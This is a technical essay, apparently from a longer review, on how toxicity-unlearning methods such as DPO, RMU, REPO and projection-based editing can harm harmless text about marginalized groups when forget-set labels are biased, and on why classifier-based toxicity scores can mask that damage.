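Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Developers normally use it to align models with people's preferences, but it can also reduce toxicity. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traced how DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Medium.

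They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 561,808 comments that Jigsaw had released with toxic or non-toxic labels. The probe used activations from the last layer, averaged over each comment, and classified 94% of the comments set aside for testing correctly. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if toxic comments were as rare as in the Wikipedia test set that Dixon and colleagues used (9.6%), calling every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time.

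The probe gave them a toxicity direction, $W_{\text{toxic}}$, which they used to search the model's weights. Part of each layer in GPT-2 works like a collection of small switches:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

When the current activation $x$ matches the key vector $k_i$, the layer adds more of the value vector $v_i$ to the activation, which makes certain words more likely to come next. Here $\sigma$ is the switch's activation function. Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the toxicity direction, which was learned from toxicity labels. Most of the examples they list promote swear words or insults. But when they broke the whole set down into its main components, one consisted of ordinary words about women, such as "breasts" and "girlfriends". They note that this component is gendered and attribute that to the dataset and the language model.

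The labels also shaped the training pairs. Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and had GPT-2 continue each one in two ways. The non-toxic version was the model's ordinary continuation. For the toxic version, they used PPLM, a technique that shifts the model's activations during generation to raise a classifier's score, with their probe as the classifier. This produced 24,576 pairs. If the word "gay" raises the probe's toxicity score, some of the "toxic" continuations could be harmless sentences about gay people.

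DPO then minimised a loss equivalent to

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_-}{r_+}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the ratio $r$ from the NPO loss, calculated for the non-toxic and the toxic continuation. The loss falls as the toxic continuation becomes less likely relative to the non-toxic one. If the "toxic" continuation is a harmless sentence about a gay couple, the pair simply teaches the model to prefer some other continuation. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score of the model's outputs on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

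Training hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. Instead, small changes across many earlier layers shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic vectors' keys less often. To confirm this, the researchers made seven of those keys ten times larger so that the shifted activations would trigger them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity didn't get worse.

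In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), one of whom also worked on the original study, corrected part of this account. They gave selected neurons in four models, including GPT-2 Medium, their post-DPO activations and left the rest of each model unchanged. The neurons most aligned with toxicity explained only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, with slightly more than half moving away from the toxicity direction and the others towards it. These results don't support the idea that DPO works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons. The value vectors had again barely changed, which supports the earlier conclusion that DPO leaves them in place.

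This suggests that putting a harmless sentence on the wrong side of a pair would make the model write such sentences less often, but the model would probably keep most of what it needs to understand them.

### Scrambling activations with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes internal activations directly. Researchers developed it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. As Atil and colleagues set it out, its forget loss is

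$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| h(t) - c\,u \right\|^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the model's activation at token $t$, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to those of the original model.

RMU's forget loss pushes the activations of every token in a mislabelled comment, including "my", "husband" and "quiet", towards the same random vector. RMU does not need a toxicity direction, so it avoids the errors a probe could add, but its forget loss does not distinguish an insult from the harmless words around it. Only the retain set limits the damage to those words.

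The borrowed loss that hardly reduced toxicity in Atil and colleagues' tests was a variant of RMU. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, using RMU with other models and training data, reduced toxicity by 27 to 29%, but GPT-2 Small then answered toxic prompts with gibberish. Its perplexity on toxic text rose from 18 to about 2,080. If a forget set contained many harmless comments about gay people, RMU might also leave a model unable to respond sensibly to such comments.

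### Removing a toxicity direction

Atil and colleagues designed a method for toxicity that pushes activations away from a specific direction instead of towards a random point. They trained a separate probe at each chosen layer, because the toxicity directions of different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They then updated nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Changing only one or two layers had little effect.

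For an activation $h$ and a toxicity direction $v$, the gradient of their forget loss at one layer is

$$\nabla_h\, (h \cdot v)^2 = 2(h \cdot v)\, v$$

The push is therefore proportional to how far the activation already extends along the toxicity direction. A harmless comment included in the forget set by accident may have almost no component in that direction, so it would have almost no effect. This gives the method some protection that gradient ascent lacks against errors in the forget set. Atil and colleagues also took their forget set from one dataset, ParaDetox, and trained the probes on another, TRuST, which helps because a comment would have to look toxic by the standards of both datasets to do much harm.

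Errors in the probe's training labels are more serious, because they can make a topic part of $v$. The update will then act on the topic in every forget example that has a component along $v$, including correctly labelled ones.

The reductions of 6 to 24% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters may not come entirely from removing the direction. The forget loss rose sharply in Olmo's late layers during training and ended above 80 in some of Qwen's late layers, even though both models' outputs became less toxic. The balance between forgetting and retaining also differed greatly between models. The method automatically adjusts the weight $\alpha$ on the retain loss, and that weight ended at 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo.

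### An example with two features

A toy model shows how label errors can distort a toxicity direction. Its activations are two numbers. The first is 1 if a text is abusive and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the text names a group and 0 if not.

In the forget set, 70% of texts are abusive and 30% name a group. In the retain set, none are abusive and 2% name a group. A simple way to find a toxicity direction is to subtract the average activation of the retain set from that of the forget set:

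$$d = (0.70,\ 0.30) - (0,\ 0.02) = (0.70,\ 0.28)$$

The developer then removes this direction from every activation $x$, an operation called projection:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

A harmless sentence that names a group has $x = (0, 1)$, so the fraction is $0.28 / 0.5684 \approx 0.49$ and the result is about $(-0.34,\ 0.86)$.

Suppose that one in ten of the abusive texts names a group. Then, of the 30 texts in every hundred in the forget set that name a group, 7 are abusive and 23 are harmless texts labelled toxic. With correct labels, the forget set would contain only the abusive texts, and the direction would be $(1.00,\ 0.08)$.

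| Sentence | Before projection | After, with label errors | After, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, names no group | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, names a group | (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.86) | (−0.08, 0.99) |
| Abusive, names no group | (1, 0) | (0.14, −0.34) | (0.01, −0.08) |
| Abusive, names a group | (1, 1) | (−0.21, 0.52) | (−0.07, 0.91) |

With correct labels, the projection removes nearly all of the abuse signal and hardly changes the group signal. With the label errors, the harmless sentence loses 14% of its group signal and gets a negative abuse value, which no text had before. The projection also removes less of the abuse signal from sentences that name no group.

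Unlike this model, real models have activations with thousands of dimensions, so they may also represent a group in directions that the projection doesn't touch, which would reduce the damage. Their features can also overlap, which could increase it. Atil and colleagues train the weights gradually instead of projecting directions out, and they use a retain loss that opposes the unlearning. They also find their directions with logistic regression rather than a difference of averages. Logistic regression can give little weight to a feature that doesn't help predict the label, but naming a group does help here, because 23 of the 30 harmless texts labelled toxic name one.

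Probes can pick up the wrong feature even when the labels are right. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for a standard kind of linear classifier. Even when some features predict the unwanted concept perfectly, the classifier will still use another feature if it also separates the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. In their example, a model predicts people's professions and should ignore gender. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the probe for gender also uses profession, and projecting out its direction can reverse the profession signal for some people. For toxicity, abuse would be the unwanted concept, and the mention of a group would be the feature damaged by removing it.

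Experiments on four datasets, three of them text, supported the proof. As the correlation grew, repeated projection removed more of the useful features, until the classifier did no better than chance. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested classifiers rather than text-generating models, so their result supports the mechanism in the two-feature example but not its numbers.

### Random errors and shared errors

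Projection can be very robust to some label errors. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, applied it to a model's weights. For each pair of a toxic and a non-toxic text, they subtracted one activation from the other. After removing a component that represents common words, they found the few directions that best account for these differences, and projected the weights $W$ away from them:

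$$W_{\text{new}} = (I - P_{\text{toxic}})\, W$$

Here $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $P_{\text{toxic}}$ picks out its toxic part. With 500 pairs, this method lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48% to 27%, compared with 36% for DPO with 2,000 pairs.

Uppaal and colleagues then swapped the labels in some of the pairs, so that the toxic text counted as non-toxic. This made DPO less effective but hardly affected the projection, even with half of the labels swapped. Swapping a pair's labels only changes the sign of its difference $t$, and the projection depends on $t t^\top$, which stays the same.

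That protects against a pair with swapped labels, but not against one with the wrong content. If a harmless sentence about a gay couple is labelled toxic and paired with a text about a bridge, the difference between them includes the topic, and swapping the labels would not change that. With enough such pairs, the topic could become one of the directions the method removes.

In another test, Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, so the projection removed something that ordinary text needs. Toxicity fell further, to 10%, but perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. That damage was easy to notice because common words appear everywhere. Damage to sentences about one small group would be much harder to see in an average over ordinary text.

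### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO), the method of Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, doesn't fix a toxicity direction in advance. The small classifier that the language model has to defeat, called the discriminator, reads the activation at each token of the toxic and non-toxic continuations. The two train together, and the language model's objective is

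$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{disc}}$$

Training the language model increases $L_{\text{disc}}$, the discriminator's error, while training the discriminator reduces it. $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's predictions on the non-toxic continuations close to the original ones.

The discriminator can use any difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to abuse. If the toxic-labelled continuations mention gay people more often than the non-toxic ones do, the word "gay" helps the discriminator tell the sets apart, and training will reduce the difference between the model's activations on that word and its activations on the words in the non-toxic continuations. The retain loss does little to prevent this if the non-toxic continuations rarely mention gay people.

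Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that pairing continuations of the same prompt keeps topic and length similar, so that the model learns to erase toxicity and not something that merely accompanies it. A shared prompt helps, but the two continuations can still introduce different topics. The pairs also came from Lee and colleagues, who had used a probe trained on Jigsaw's labels to guide the generation of the toxic continuations. Any false association in the probe could therefore have reached REPO's training data.

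This table gives the average toxicity scores that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured for the models' outputs on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |

REPO had the lowest scores, with DPO close behind. The methods differed more in how they changed the models internally. REPO changed the weights more than DPO or NPO did, especially from the middle layers onwards. In the researchers' example, REPO changed activations mainly on the toxic words, while DPO and NPO made smaller changes spread over more of the sentence. Suppressed toxicity can return after further training, but less of it returned with REPO than with DPO in these tests.

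A more capable discriminator reduced toxicity more. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell from 0.512 to 0.240 with a one-layer discriminator and to 0.191 with a two-layer one, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 28. But a better discriminator may also be better at detecting subtle signs of a dialect or group, if those signs help predict the labels.

### Whether deeper erasure makes label errors costlier

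DPO left the toxic vectors in the model, and Lee and colleagues could reactivate them by changing seven other vectors. A harmless ability that DPO suppressed by mistake would probably survive in the same way, and a developer who noticed the problem might restore it with a little training.

REPO is meant to remove the information that makes such recovery possible. If label errors made mentions of gay people part of that information, the model could become worse at both reading and writing about gay people. The resistance to further training that keeps abuse from returning could also make this mistake harder to repair.

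This is an inference from how the methods work, and there is a reason to doubt it. REPO's changes seem more precise than DPO's, so it may do less damage to harmless text when the labels are good, but with bad labels the same precision could concentrate the damage on words such as "gay".

None of these studies directly tested how unlearning methods act on text that a classifier has mislabelled. Uppaal and colleagues swapped labels at random, which doesn't imitate consistent errors about one group. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) examined forget sets with missing words, text rewritten by a language model and watermarked text, but not harmless text labelled toxic.

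To test this directly, researchers could start with a forget set of confirmed abuse and replace 0%, 10% and 30% of it with harmless comments about one group. They would run DPO, NPO and REPO on each version and compare how well the models read and write other harmless comments about that group. Briefly training each model on a few such comments would then show how much of any lost ability came back. If REPO's models lost more and recovered less as the share of harmless comments rose, that would confirm the inference.

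## Protecting harmless text about the same groups

The retain set is a developer's main protection against label errors that affect the weight update, but it mostly protects text similar to the examples it contains.

### Why Wikipedia text gives little protection

Like Atil and colleagues, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues based their retained text on WikiText, which presumably contains very little slang, African American English (AAE) or first-person writing about being gay.

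If a developer combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the earlier estimate of how one step changes the loss on some other text $x$ needs a second term:

$$\Delta L_x \approx \eta\,(g_F \cdot g_x - \alpha\, g_R \cdot g_x)$$

where $g_F$, $g_R$ and $g_x$ are the loss gradients for the forget set, the retain set and $x$. The first product is the damage from the forget set, and the second is the protection from the retain set. To take invented figures, let $x$ be a harmless comment by a gay man, with a first product of 0.5, and let $\alpha$ be 1. If the retain set is Wikipedia and the second product is only 0.05, the comment still suffers 90% of the damage. If the retain set consists of similar comments and the product is 0.4, it suffers 20%.

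Similarity in sentence structure seems to matter as well as similarity in topic. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made language models forget facts about particular people or things. Performance fell most on questions that shared the forget set's sentence structure, and adding such questions to the retain set protected them. If the same is true for toxic comments, an encyclopedia is a poor retain set, because few of its sentences are structured like comments.

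One result, however, suggests that the retained text may not need to be closely related to the text being protected. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model forget famous people while retaining facts about others connected with them. Replacing the closely related retained text with Wikipedia text lowered the score on the connected people only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56 in one setup and from 0.62 to 0.60 in another. But Wikipedia contains many facts about famous people, so it was probably a close match for the text that needed protection.

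### Adjacent and remote text

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into an adjacent set, which contains the examples most closely related to the forget set, and a remote set, which contains the rest. If the forget set is abuse of LGBTQ people, harmless sentences about LGBTQ people are adjacent and sentences about other groups are remote.

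"Entanglement" refers to the connection between the forget set and the adjacent set. When a model represents two texts similarly, an update that changes its response to one tends to change its response to the other. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared splits of the same data with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method did worst on the high-entanglement split. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that, in language models, the retained examples closest to the forget set lost the most.

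Unlearning can damage a model's handling of harmless text that shares only one word with the forget set. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked it which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model answered correctly, but after five of the six unlearning methods it gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The researchers attribute this to the word having appeared only in the forget set. Unlearning could do the same damage to an identity term that is common in the forget set and absent from the retain set.

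Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used RMU, which scrambles activations, to remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B, with WikiText as the retain set. Accuracy on a general multiple-choice exam fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%. When a question about hazardous knowledge preceded each harmless exam question, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the model could name the pigment that makes plants green but wrote nonsense when a preface mentioned biosecurity.

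### The ToxiGen experiment

Cheng and colleagues directly measured the damage to harmless text about a marginalized group. They used ToxiGen, a dataset of about 250,000 machine-written sentences about 13 social groups. Roughly half the sentences are toxic. To simulate biased data, they relabelled all the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. They trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, to label sentences as toxic or normal. The trained model classified 85% of the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal.

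The researchers then tried to correct the classifier by unlearning. The forget set contained the toxic LGBTQ sentences with their wrong labels, the adjacent set contained the harmless LGBTQ sentences, and the remote set contained everything else. The table gives accuracy on the training data. In the forget column, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Method | Forget: toxic LGBTQ sentences | Adjacent: harmless LGBTQ sentences | Remote: all other sentences |
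|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| Further training on the retain set | 50.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.3% | 70.3% | 79.4% |
| SalUn | 13.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GDR | 20.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 12.0% | 88.9% | 92.7% |

With only two labels, every error the classifier makes on adjacent text is a harmless sentence labelled toxic. SalUn raised the error rate on adjacent text from 2% to 39%, a loss of 37 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 7 on remote text. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 28 points on adjacent text and 13 on remote text. GDR, which adjusts the forget and retain gradients where they conflict, lowered it by 12 points on adjacent text and 1 on remote text.

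If ToxiGen's original labels are right, all of this happened with a forget set that contained only abuse. A correctly chosen forget set therefore doesn't protect harmless text about the same group.

Average accuracy would have hidden much of the damage. If the 13 groups are about equally large, harmless LGBTQ sentences make up only 4% of the retain set. Accuracy on the whole set would then have stayed at about 92.5% with Cheng and colleagues' method, even though the share of harmless LGBTQ sentences classified as toxic rose from 2% to 11%. For language models, *PreUnlearn* (2026) similarly proposes scoring damage to closely related passages separately.

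Cheng and colleagues' method had the best balance in the table, but its lead over GDR on adjacent text is uncertain. GDR's score varied by about 5 points between three runs, and on unseen sentences the two methods reached 85.9% and 83.9%. Retraining the classifier from scratch without the forget set did better than either, with 8.6% accuracy on the forget set and 93.7% on the adjacent set. Retraining is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model.

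### How the two-stage method works

Cheng and colleagues first make the model unlearn the forget set without protecting the adjacent set, then repair the damage. Let $\ell_F$, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_R$ be the average prediction losses on the forget, adjacent and remote sets.

In the first stage, the method raises $\ell_F$ as far as it can while holding $\ell_R$ at its original value. If $d$ is the amount by which $\ell_R$ has risen, the method minimises

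$$-\ell_F + \lambda d + \frac{\mu}{2} d^2$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the method adds $\mu d$ to it after each step. The penalty keeps growing as long as the remote loss is too high, so the developer doesn't have to find the right weight by trial and error.

The first stage leaves out the adjacent set because its gradients conflict with forgetting. In a test on images, the model had to forget one kind of fish and keep four others. When the researchers constrained the loss on all retained images, the model still recognised 7% of the forget images. When they constrained only the remote ones, it recognised none, but its accuracy on the other fish fell to almost zero. (These results follow the paper's text; the row labels in its table are the other way round.) The second stage restored accuracy on the other fish to 98%.

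The second stage lowers $\ell_A$ by gradient projection. An ordinary step would move the weights against the adjacent gradient $g_A$. The method first subtracts the part of $g_A$ that lies in $V$, the space spanned by the forget and remote gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_A - \text{Proj}_V\, g_A)$$

The remaining step is orthogonal to the gradients of $\ell_F$ and $\ell_R$, so a small enough step improves performance on the adjacent set and leaves both losses almost unchanged.

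However, the average loss can stay the same while some of the forgotten behaviour returns. Suppose the classifier has just stopped calling four toxic sentences normal, and each has a loss of 3 on the label "normal". With two labels, the classifier chooses "normal" whenever that loss is below about 0.69. Training it to call harmless LGBTQ sentences normal also lowers the loss on the toxic sentences that most resemble them. The four losses might become 0.5, 0.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The average is still 3, but the classifier calls two of the four toxic sentences normal again.

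Cheng and colleagues therefore also track the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget losses from the end of the first stage, $a_1 \leq \dots \leq a_N$, and the current ones, $b_1 \leq \dots \leq b_N$, and compute the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2$$

In the example, this is 6.25, although the average hasn't changed. The method replaces $\ell_F$ in the projection with $\frac{1}{2}\ell_F + \frac{1}{2}W_2^2$, which blocks steps that would spread the losses apart.

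The penalty can also make the model worse at recognising what it should keep. In another image test, the model had to forget bees but keep other insects. With the penalty, it recognised only 1% of the bee images it had trained on, compared with 20% without the penalty. But it also recognised fewer unseen images of other insects, 81% compared with 87%.

### Where the adjacent labels come from

The ToxiGen experiment does not show how well the method would work on a text generator. If unlearning removes too much from a classifier, the classifier labels harmless sentences about the same groups as toxic. A generator might instead avoid the topic, write about it badly or misread it.

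ToxiGen also labels each sentence with the group it is about, whereas ordinary web text has no such labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToxiGen's sentences as grammatical, superficially polite and free of explicit slurs and profanity. The harmless ones are therefore unlikely to include much dialect or many reclaimed slurs, the kinds of text that toxicity classifiers most often misclassify.

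The most serious difficulty is that the method depends on correct labels for the adjacent set. Cheng and colleagues had ToxiGen's original labels, but a developer may have only the biased classifier that chose the forget set. In the invented collection of a million comments described earlier, 47,500 of the AAE comments were harmless, and the classifier wrongly flagged 4,750 of those. If the developer used the unflagged AAE comments as the adjacent set, it would contain 42,750 harmless comments and 500 abusive ones that the classifier had missed. Almost 99% of the set would be harmless, but it would include none of the 4,750 wrongly flagged comments, which most need protection. The second stage would also train the model to keep its behaviour on the 500 abusive ones.

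Cheng and colleagues tested mistakes in the adjacent set, again on images. They moved 20% of the adjacent examples into the remote set, or 20% of the remote examples into the adjacent set, and the results changed only modestly. They also selected adjacent images automatically by their similarity to the forget set, with comparable results. Neither test involved confusing adjacent examples with forget examples, which is the mistake a biased toxicity classifier makes. Similarity to the abuse cannot be used to tell which of the similar comments are harmless.

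### Building an adjacent retain set

A better adjacent set needs examples chosen independently of the classifier. Peleg and colleagues' retain set for the Challenger disaster included three kinds of closely related question, each with a counterpart for toxicity. The last column shows what a developer could retain alongside a hateful HateCheck sentence, "That's only natural for a queer like you".

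| Shared with the forget set | Question about Challenger | Invented example for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The year of the shuttle's first flight | "My wife and I have run this bakery for twenty years." |
| Sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished | "That's only natural for a beginner like you." |
| Word | The depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench | "The queer film festival still needs volunteers." |

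Training on this fuller data improved retention for five of the six methods that Peleg and colleagues tested. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set improved the most, with its score on retained questions rising from 23.8% to 45.2%. The original model scored 51.1%.

The HateCheck sentence and the film festival text are a contrast pair, since they use the same word but only one is hateful. With enough of these pairs, the word would no longer indicate which set a text belongs to. In the earlier two-feature example, 30% of the forget set and 2% of the retain set named a group, so the toxicity direction was (0.70, 0.28). If 30% of the retain set also named a group, the direction would be (0.70, 0), and removing it would leave the group signal intact, even though 23 of every 30 forget texts naming a group were mislabelled. However, the retain set has to balance each affected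 word or feature, so filling it with the word "gay" wouldn't protect a reclaimed slur.

Language models can write some of this text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, had GPT-4 write commonsense facts about social groups and checked them by hand. They then measured how often BERT, a model that fills in missing words, gave the same answers before and after various debiasing methods. One method based on unlearning preserved 71% of its answers about gender and 79% about race. The facts are plain statements such as "My mom gives birth to me", so they would be a poor test of how unlearning affects slang or dialect.

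To protect harmless text about these groups, a developer needs help from people who belong to them. They could read comments that the classifier flagged, pick out the harmless ones, and write a harmless counterpart for each kind of abuse. If ToxiGen's groups are equally large, the adjacent set in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had about 8,700 training sentences, which one person could read in roughly 72 hours at thirty seconds each. Several people should judge each comment, since members of a group often disagree, and different people should write the examples for the final test.

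The set may also need to cover groups other than the one the forget set attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that reducing one bias also changes parameters associated with related biases, giving race and religion as an example. A developer who unlearns abuse of Muslims should therefore also check harmless text about Arabs.

A retain set that closely matches the forget set can make forgetting harder. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), a variant of RMU reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 54.7% to about 27% when the retained text was general, but only to 43.5% when it came from the same field as the forget set. Similarly, if a developer protects harmless text about certain groups, the model might keep more of its ability to write abuse about those groups.

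### Tests on text generators

Most of the evidence that adjacent text needs protection in text generators comes from work on removing facts and hazardous knowledge. Atil and colleagues tested their less toxic models on a general knowledge exam, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested theirs on WikiText. Neither team measured the effect on harmless text about the groups that toxic comments attack. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' paired continuations resemble contrast pairs, but the two continuations in a pair are not guaranteed to mention the same group.

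Ling and colleagues propose a remedy that could also work for toxicity. Their method moves the activations of forget text towards those of the most similar retained text, whereas RMU moves them towards a random point. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one was 42.2% with this method, 29.5% with RMU and 55.9% for the original model. The method removed roughly as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU did.

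The choice of retain set would matter even more with this method, because the retained text also determines where the activations end up. If the forget set contained harmless comments in AAE and the retain set were WikiText, the update would pull the model's representation of those comments towards its representation of encyclopedia prose. The model might still respond fluently, but with less information about how the comments differed from standard English.

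## Why a lower toxicity score does not show what was removed

Developers usually test an unlearned model by having it complete provocative prompts and scoring the completions with a toxicity classifier. They count a lower score as success. But if the classifier shares the errors in the forget set's labels, the score will also fall when the model avoids harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic.

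Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 40 are abusive and another 60 are harmless but mention gay people. The classifier flags 30 of the abusive texts, 30 of those 60 harmless ones and nothing else, so the toxicity rate is 6%. One unlearning method stops the model from writing abuse. Another stops it from mentioning gay people and leaves the abuse unchanged. Both methods cut the rate to 3%, but the model still writes 40 abusive texts after the second.

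Hartmann and colleagues call this problem circular evaluation. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective API to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. In the loop they describe, researchers label a dataset with Perspective's scores, train a model on those labels and grade the model with Perspective. An error in the scores affects every stage, so researchers can't detect it at any of them.

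### Labels and scorers in four studies

In four of the studies described earlier, the labels and the scorer are closely related. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Study | Source of toxicity labels | Retain text | Toxicity scorer | Utility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues (2022) | Civil Comments, scores above 0.8 | None | Detoxify | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
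| Lee and colleagues (2024) | Probe trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments | GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences | Perspective API | Perplexity on WikiText-2, word overlap with Wikipedia |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) | The pairs made with Lee and colleagues' probe | The non-toxic half of those pairs | Perspective API | The same two tests, plus MMLU for Gemma 2B |
| Atil and colleagues (2026) | ParaDetox for the forget set, TRuST for the probes | WikiText | Classifier from the TRuST project | MMLU |

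The overlap is easiest to see in the work by Atil and colleagues, where both the probes and the scoring classifier depend on TRuST data. They sensibly chose that classifier because it generalised better than the alternatives. But if TRuST's raters had over-flagged a dialect, the update would push the model away from that dialect, and the resulting drop in the classifier's toxicity score would look like progress. Taking the forget set from ParaDetox reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

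Their summary measure has the same weakness. It multiplies the share of non-toxic output by MMLU accuracy, corrected for guessing:

$$S = (1 - T) \times \frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where $T$ is toxicity and $A$ is accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure rose from 0.34 to 0.43. Neither factor need fall if a model gets worse at reading African American English (AAE), since the exam doesn't test that.

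In an appendix, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues explain that they used neither human raters nor a second classifier because they wanted their results to be comparable with earlier papers. They also argue that their method, REPO, never trains against Perspective, and they cite evidence from inside the model that it mostly changes neurons associated with toxicity. Neither argument fully resolves the problem, because REPO's training pairs came from a probe trained on labels from Jigsaw, which also built Perspective, and the researchers used a toxicity probe to decide which neurons were toxic.

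The same classifier can show toxicity falling by one measure and rising by another. After Ilharco and colleagues used gradient ascent, none of the model's outputs were classified as toxic, but the average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45 because the model produced gibberish that got middling scores below the threshold. With their own method, the number of outputs classified as toxic fell from 48 in a thousand to 8. A person could read all 56 of these outputs in half an hour and see whether the text that disappeared had been abusive.

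### What human raters found

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They reduced toxicity without unlearning, by filtering the training data with Perspective, rejecting outputs that another classifier scored as toxic, and steering the model's activations as it generated text. In the original model, 87% of toxic prompts produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 among 25 samples. With all three methods combined, this fell to 8%.

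The researchers then had 49 people rate 300 outputs from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per output. The human ratings improved along with the scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found much less toxicity than the scores indicated, and the gap widened as the methods got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these outputs were false positives. One described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90, presumably because "spiciness" begins with the letters of an ethnic slur.

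Many of the false positives mentioned identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's outputs, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged (scored above 0.5). For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. Fewer outputs were flagged overall, so this rise doesn't mean that the model wrote more about gay people. One of the researchers read 50 flagged outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

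As with forget sets, most flagged outputs are false positives when abuse is rare enough. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abuse and flags 1% of harmless text. If 10% of a model's outputs are abusive, about 10% of the flagged outputs are harmless. If unlearning cuts the abuse to 0.5%, about 71% of the flagged outputs are harmless. The classifier now flags 1.4% of all outputs, and a developer can lower that figure more by suppressing the harmless flagged text than by removing the remaining abuse.

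The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings also fell, from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 when the researchers added output filtering. When they also added activation steering, the correlation returned to 0.49, although only three of the outputs in that sample scored above 0.75.

Welbl and colleagues also prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE tweets and 14% of tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters' average toxicity scores were 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English. With only 100 outputs per dialect, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.10, so a moderate gap in either direction is still possible.

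The raters followed instructions adapted from Perspective's own, so their disagreement with the classifier can't come from a different definition of toxicity. This makes the disagreement stronger evidence of error, but it also means the ratings can't show whether the definition suits the groups concerned. The researchers didn't tell raters about dialect, and they considered reclaimed slurs unsafe in machine-written text because a language model doesn't belong to any group.

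### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

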